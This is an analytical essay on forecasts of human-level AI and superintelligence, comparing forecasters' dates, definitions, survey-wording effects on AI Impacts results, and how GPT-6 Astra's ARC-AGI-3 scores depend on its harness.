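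Paul Christiano, who had once advised Cotra on her compute model, estimated a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### What divides Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later in November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's probability as above 50% and Erdil's as around 20%, a difference of at least a factor of four in odds. Both regarded this as a fairly small disagreement, since even 20% would justify serious preparation.

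Erdil said the main difference was how much each believes in a "software-only singularity", in which AI repeatedly improves itself by making more efficient use of a roughly fixed supply of chips and data from the outside world. This loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before stopping, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. In terms of the growth model, he doubts that λ stays well above β for long enough when computing power is fixed.

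Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Once that happens, he thinks it more likely than not that progress will accelerate a lot and that the weaknesses of present systems, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, will disappear fairly quickly.

The probabilities of these two steps multiply. For illustration, someone who gives full automation before 2029 a 75% chance needs to give the explosion at least a two-thirds chance of following in order to reach 50% overall. Someone who puts the two chances at 50% and 40% gets 20%. So two people can end up as far apart as Kokotajlo and Erdil without disagreeing drastically about either step.

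Kokotajlo's last step also bears on the objection that human-level AI requires new discoveries. If AI can do the research, it may find whatever is missing, and the slow pace of earlier human discoveries is a poor guide to how long that would take. Patel has moved toward this view. He spent about a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he stands by that argument but expects superintelligence by 2030. The weakness in this view is that a system without the missing ability may not be able to do the research needed to find it.

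Erdil's views also show that the dates for human-level AI and an explosion can be far apart. His median date for full automation is 2040, well within most people's lifetimes, but he considers an explosion before 2029 unlikely. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicts that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

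## What counts as human-level, and why current forecasts differ by decades

Kokotajlo's date of 2027 is for superintelligence and Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation, so the thirteen-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains more generally that "different people are talking about different things." Current dates for something like human-level AI range from 2028 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they also differ in what they count as human-level.

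### The current forecasts side by side

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines two levels of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses one demanding standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years.

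Metaculus runs separate questions on a weak and a full version of general AI, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. For the weak version, the system must pass a modest Turing test, score 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. For the full version, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve difficult programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions.

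The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two milestones, one for tasks and one for occupations.

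The AI Futures Project's dates are for a lower bar, because they concern only the work of an AI company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a date for the automated coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer forecast for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | What AI has to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
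| Kokotajlo, automated coder (lower bar) | April 2026 | Be so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher (lower bar) | November 2026 | Be good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI | During 2027 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | About 2026 | Handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 2028 |
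| Metaculus, weak version | July 2026 | Pass four tests, none of them physical | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, AGI | October 2026 | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 (his estimate, not a stated median) |
| Legg, full AGI | About 2026 | Match the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements | Three to six years after minimal AGI, so about 2031–2034 |
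| Metaculus, full version | July 2026 | Pass four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Erdil, full automation | November 2026 | "Full automation", with no further definition in Patel's summary | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, all tasks | December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
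| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, all occupations | December 2024 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

The superhuman researcher seems to arrive before the coder only because the AI Futures Project chose the researcher's date seven months after the coder's, once METR had published its report on Anthropic.

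The forecasts also make different assumptions. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. Metaculus's dates assume none of these things. The other groups' dates would be somewhat later without their assumptions.

### How much of the gap comes from the target

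Among people who expect fast progress, a stricter definition of human-level AI moves the forecast date back by only a few years. Legg's forecasts for his two definitions are three to six years apart, and Metaculus's are about four years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts chose 2050, which is 16 to 19 years later than Legg's date for full AGI. Their definition is, if anything, easier to meet than his, since a 90th-percentile physicist doesn't have to produce a new theory of physics. Most of the difference must therefore come from how fast they expect AI to improve. They expected generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

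The two sources of disagreement multiply, though, because

years between two bars = distance between them ÷ speed of progress.

Suppose the weak bar is one unit of progress away and the full bar three units. A forecaster who expects half a unit a year will date them 2 and 6 years ahead, roughly as Metaculus did. One who expects a tenth of a unit a year will date them 10 and 30 years ahead. They agree on how much progress each bar requires, but moving from the weak bar to the full one adds 4 years to the first forecast and 20 to the second. Loose definitions therefore do more harm in slow forecasts than in fast ones.

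Forecasts can also change when the definition of the milestone stays the same. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that in December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, with Kokotajlo saying "around 2030". By April his median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of that change came from a new judgment about how long a task the coder must handle. He had expected an automated coder only once an AI could complete tasks of three working years with 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time, which is roughly a third of the eighteen-month revision.

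Fisher and Severini (2025) argue instead, in *Making AI Inevitable*, that people who expect AI to transform society and people who don't are divided mainly by their views of history, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether its growth continues or levels off. Their oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and calls himself "mildly depressed".

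This probably explains some of the difference between the institute's experts and the AI Futures Project, since both have seen much the same benchmark results. But it can't explain the largest gap in the table, which AI Impacts found by asking members of the same group of researchers two questions about nearly the same thing.

### How a survey question moves the answer by 56 years

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its other milestone, full automation of labour, is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

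In the latest survey, researchers' median date was 2042 for AI that can do every task but 2098 for AI that can do every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The gap was wider in earlier rounds, at more than a century in 2022. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But if it assigned the questions at random, the two groups should hold similar views, which would mean that a typical researcher's date depends heavily on which question they were asked.

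Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but the survey's definition requires only that the machines *could* be built. Respondents may still have pictured employers replacing people. The order of the questions may matter too. Respondents who were asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and it is easier to agree that machines could do "every task" in the abstract than after picturing a surgeon's work.

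AI Impacts also varies how it asks for a date. Some respondents name the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and others give the chance that it will happen by a stated year. In earlier rounds, the second question tended to produce later dates.

To turn these answers into one median, analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgment calls. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40, without naming a 50% date. If the analyst assumes a constant yearly chance, that date falls about 64 years ahead, while an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale of time puts it at about 70. A date depends more on the choice of curve the further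 it lies beyond the years respondents were considering, so 2098 is a much less reliable estimate than 2042.

The respondents had all published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Such a low response rate could hide a bias, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most of the groups it compared in the 2023 round had responded at similar rates. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. A clearer weakness is that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers know more about unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in them.

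The answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the date for every task moved five years earlier, so a survey taken now might well give a date in the 2030s.

It is better to quote 2042 and 2098 together than to quote 2042 alone. If AI Impacts averaged the two groups' probabilities, the combined median would fall between those years.

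### What the slower forecasts imply for a lifetime

Even the slower forecasters in the table think human-level AI within a lifetime is likely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the chance by 2050 is about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

This is approximate because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. For example, three panelists might give AGI chances of 90%, 80% and 30% of arriving this century and, if it does, chances of 30%, 50% and 90% of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. Multiplying the medians works if the panelists who think AGI is more likely this century also expect it sooner.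 That seems plausible for a real panel, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

By the same figures, the panel's overall median date falls some years after 2050, because the total reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). Comparing 2050 with Erdil's 2040 therefore makes the panel look a little less cautious than it is.

For a child born in 2026, the forecast chance that human-level AI arrives within their lifetime is close to the full 80%. For someone now 40 who lives to 80, it is the chance of arrival by 2066. If the 40 percentage points left after 2050 were spread evenly over the rest of the century, about 13 of them would fall by 2066, bringing the total to 53%. The true figure is probably higher, because most forecasters put more probability on the earlier decades.

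The researchers who were asked about every occupation gave later dates still, but their median of 2098 implies roughly an even chance by the end of the century. In 2023 the median answer to the same question was 2116. Both surveys also set a higher bar than human-level AI in the ordinary sense. A machine that does the work about as well as people, at the same cost, would satisfy the lifetime claim but not the surveys' standard of "better and more cheaply" in every occupation.

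### Whether the bar has already been met

Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In the Cybernews poll a month later, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, existed.

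*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a January interview in which a journalist said Sam Altman wished people could agree that AI had already passed AGI. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. He heads a rival laboratory, so he has a commercial interest too, but his objection is sound if AGI means matching every human ability.

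The result people cite most for Astra is its score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's tests. The test puts a system into simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the system has to work out by trial what each move does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a system scores better if it needs few moves compared with them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

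The foundation reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a game goes on. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

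One can fairly argue for the higher number, since a customer uses the model together with its software, and people may take notes when they work. OpenAI's memory features belong to the system if they help equally with unfamiliar work of any kind, but if they help mainly with games like these, some of the skill is the engineers'. Running the unchanged setup on a different kind of unfamiliar task would show which is true.

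Even a perfect score would demonstrate only a small part of human ability. The games involve no language, specialist knowledge or work with colleagues, and none lasts for months. They test whether a system can learn something new quickly. Language models had done badly at this, so Astra's result weakens the objection that they can't do it, but it can't establish that this was the only ability missing.

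A better sign, Chollet has suggested, is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Legg's proposed test for AGI is similar. Once a system had passed tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks, teams with full access to it would spend months searching for weaknesses, and it would qualify only if they found none.

Present systems would quickly fail that search. OpenAI estimated that, even after Astra's release, its agents working alone failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

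### Uneven ability and physical work

Claims that AGI has arrived often rely on exam results, which are weaker evidence of general ability in AI than in people. Someone who can solve very hard mathematics problems can almost always plan a week's work or notice an obvious mistake, but a model that solves the same problems may lack those abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that AI can solve difficult mathematics and still make basic errors of logic. Hassabis lists consistency, memory over long tasks and learning from experience among the problems left to solve.

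Because AI's abilities are uneven, it could do most tasks long before it can do the last one, which sets the date for "every task". Amodei's definition, AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", allows exceptions, while the AI Impacts questions allow none.

The best evidence on ordinary work suggests that AI is improving in its weak areas as well as its strong ones. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the autumn of 2025. Progress was broad, with little sign of sudden gains limited to one narrow group of tasks.

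If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. That is close to human level on a loose definition but far from it on a strict one, because the standard was only minimally sufficient quality and the study covered only work that is mainly text. A model with a 92% success rate per task would also complete 20 tasks in a row only 19% of the time, assuming that failures are independent.

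Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, human-level AI may have no single arrival date, and more and more people may instead concede over a period of years that it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute handles this by asking whether most panelists agree that it has arrived. This test can settle the question, but the date it gives could be well after the technology exists if panelists are slow to change their minds.

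Forecasters also disagree about whether human-level AI must include physical ability. In the January interview, Hassabis said AGI should match the best scientists and artists and also have physical intelligence, up to the level of elite athletes, and he put it 5 to 10 years away. By October, his estimate was 2028 or 2029. Free Press Journal describes his October definition as human-level cognition and doesn't mention physical ability, so some of the apparent change in his forecast may come from a less demanding definition. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take AI seriously. Marcus agrees with the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

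To test the cognitive part of his standard, Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost no human could pass. The test is reasonable for AI that matches humanity's best, but a system could fail it and still do nearly everyone's job.

For most questions about human-level AI, it is better to leave out physical work, because a system doesn't need hands to do AI research or most office jobs. A forecast of full automation should include physical work, so it also depends on when someone can build robots and run them for less than a plumber or a nurse costs. Neither training compute nor METR's task lengths can show how soon that will happen.
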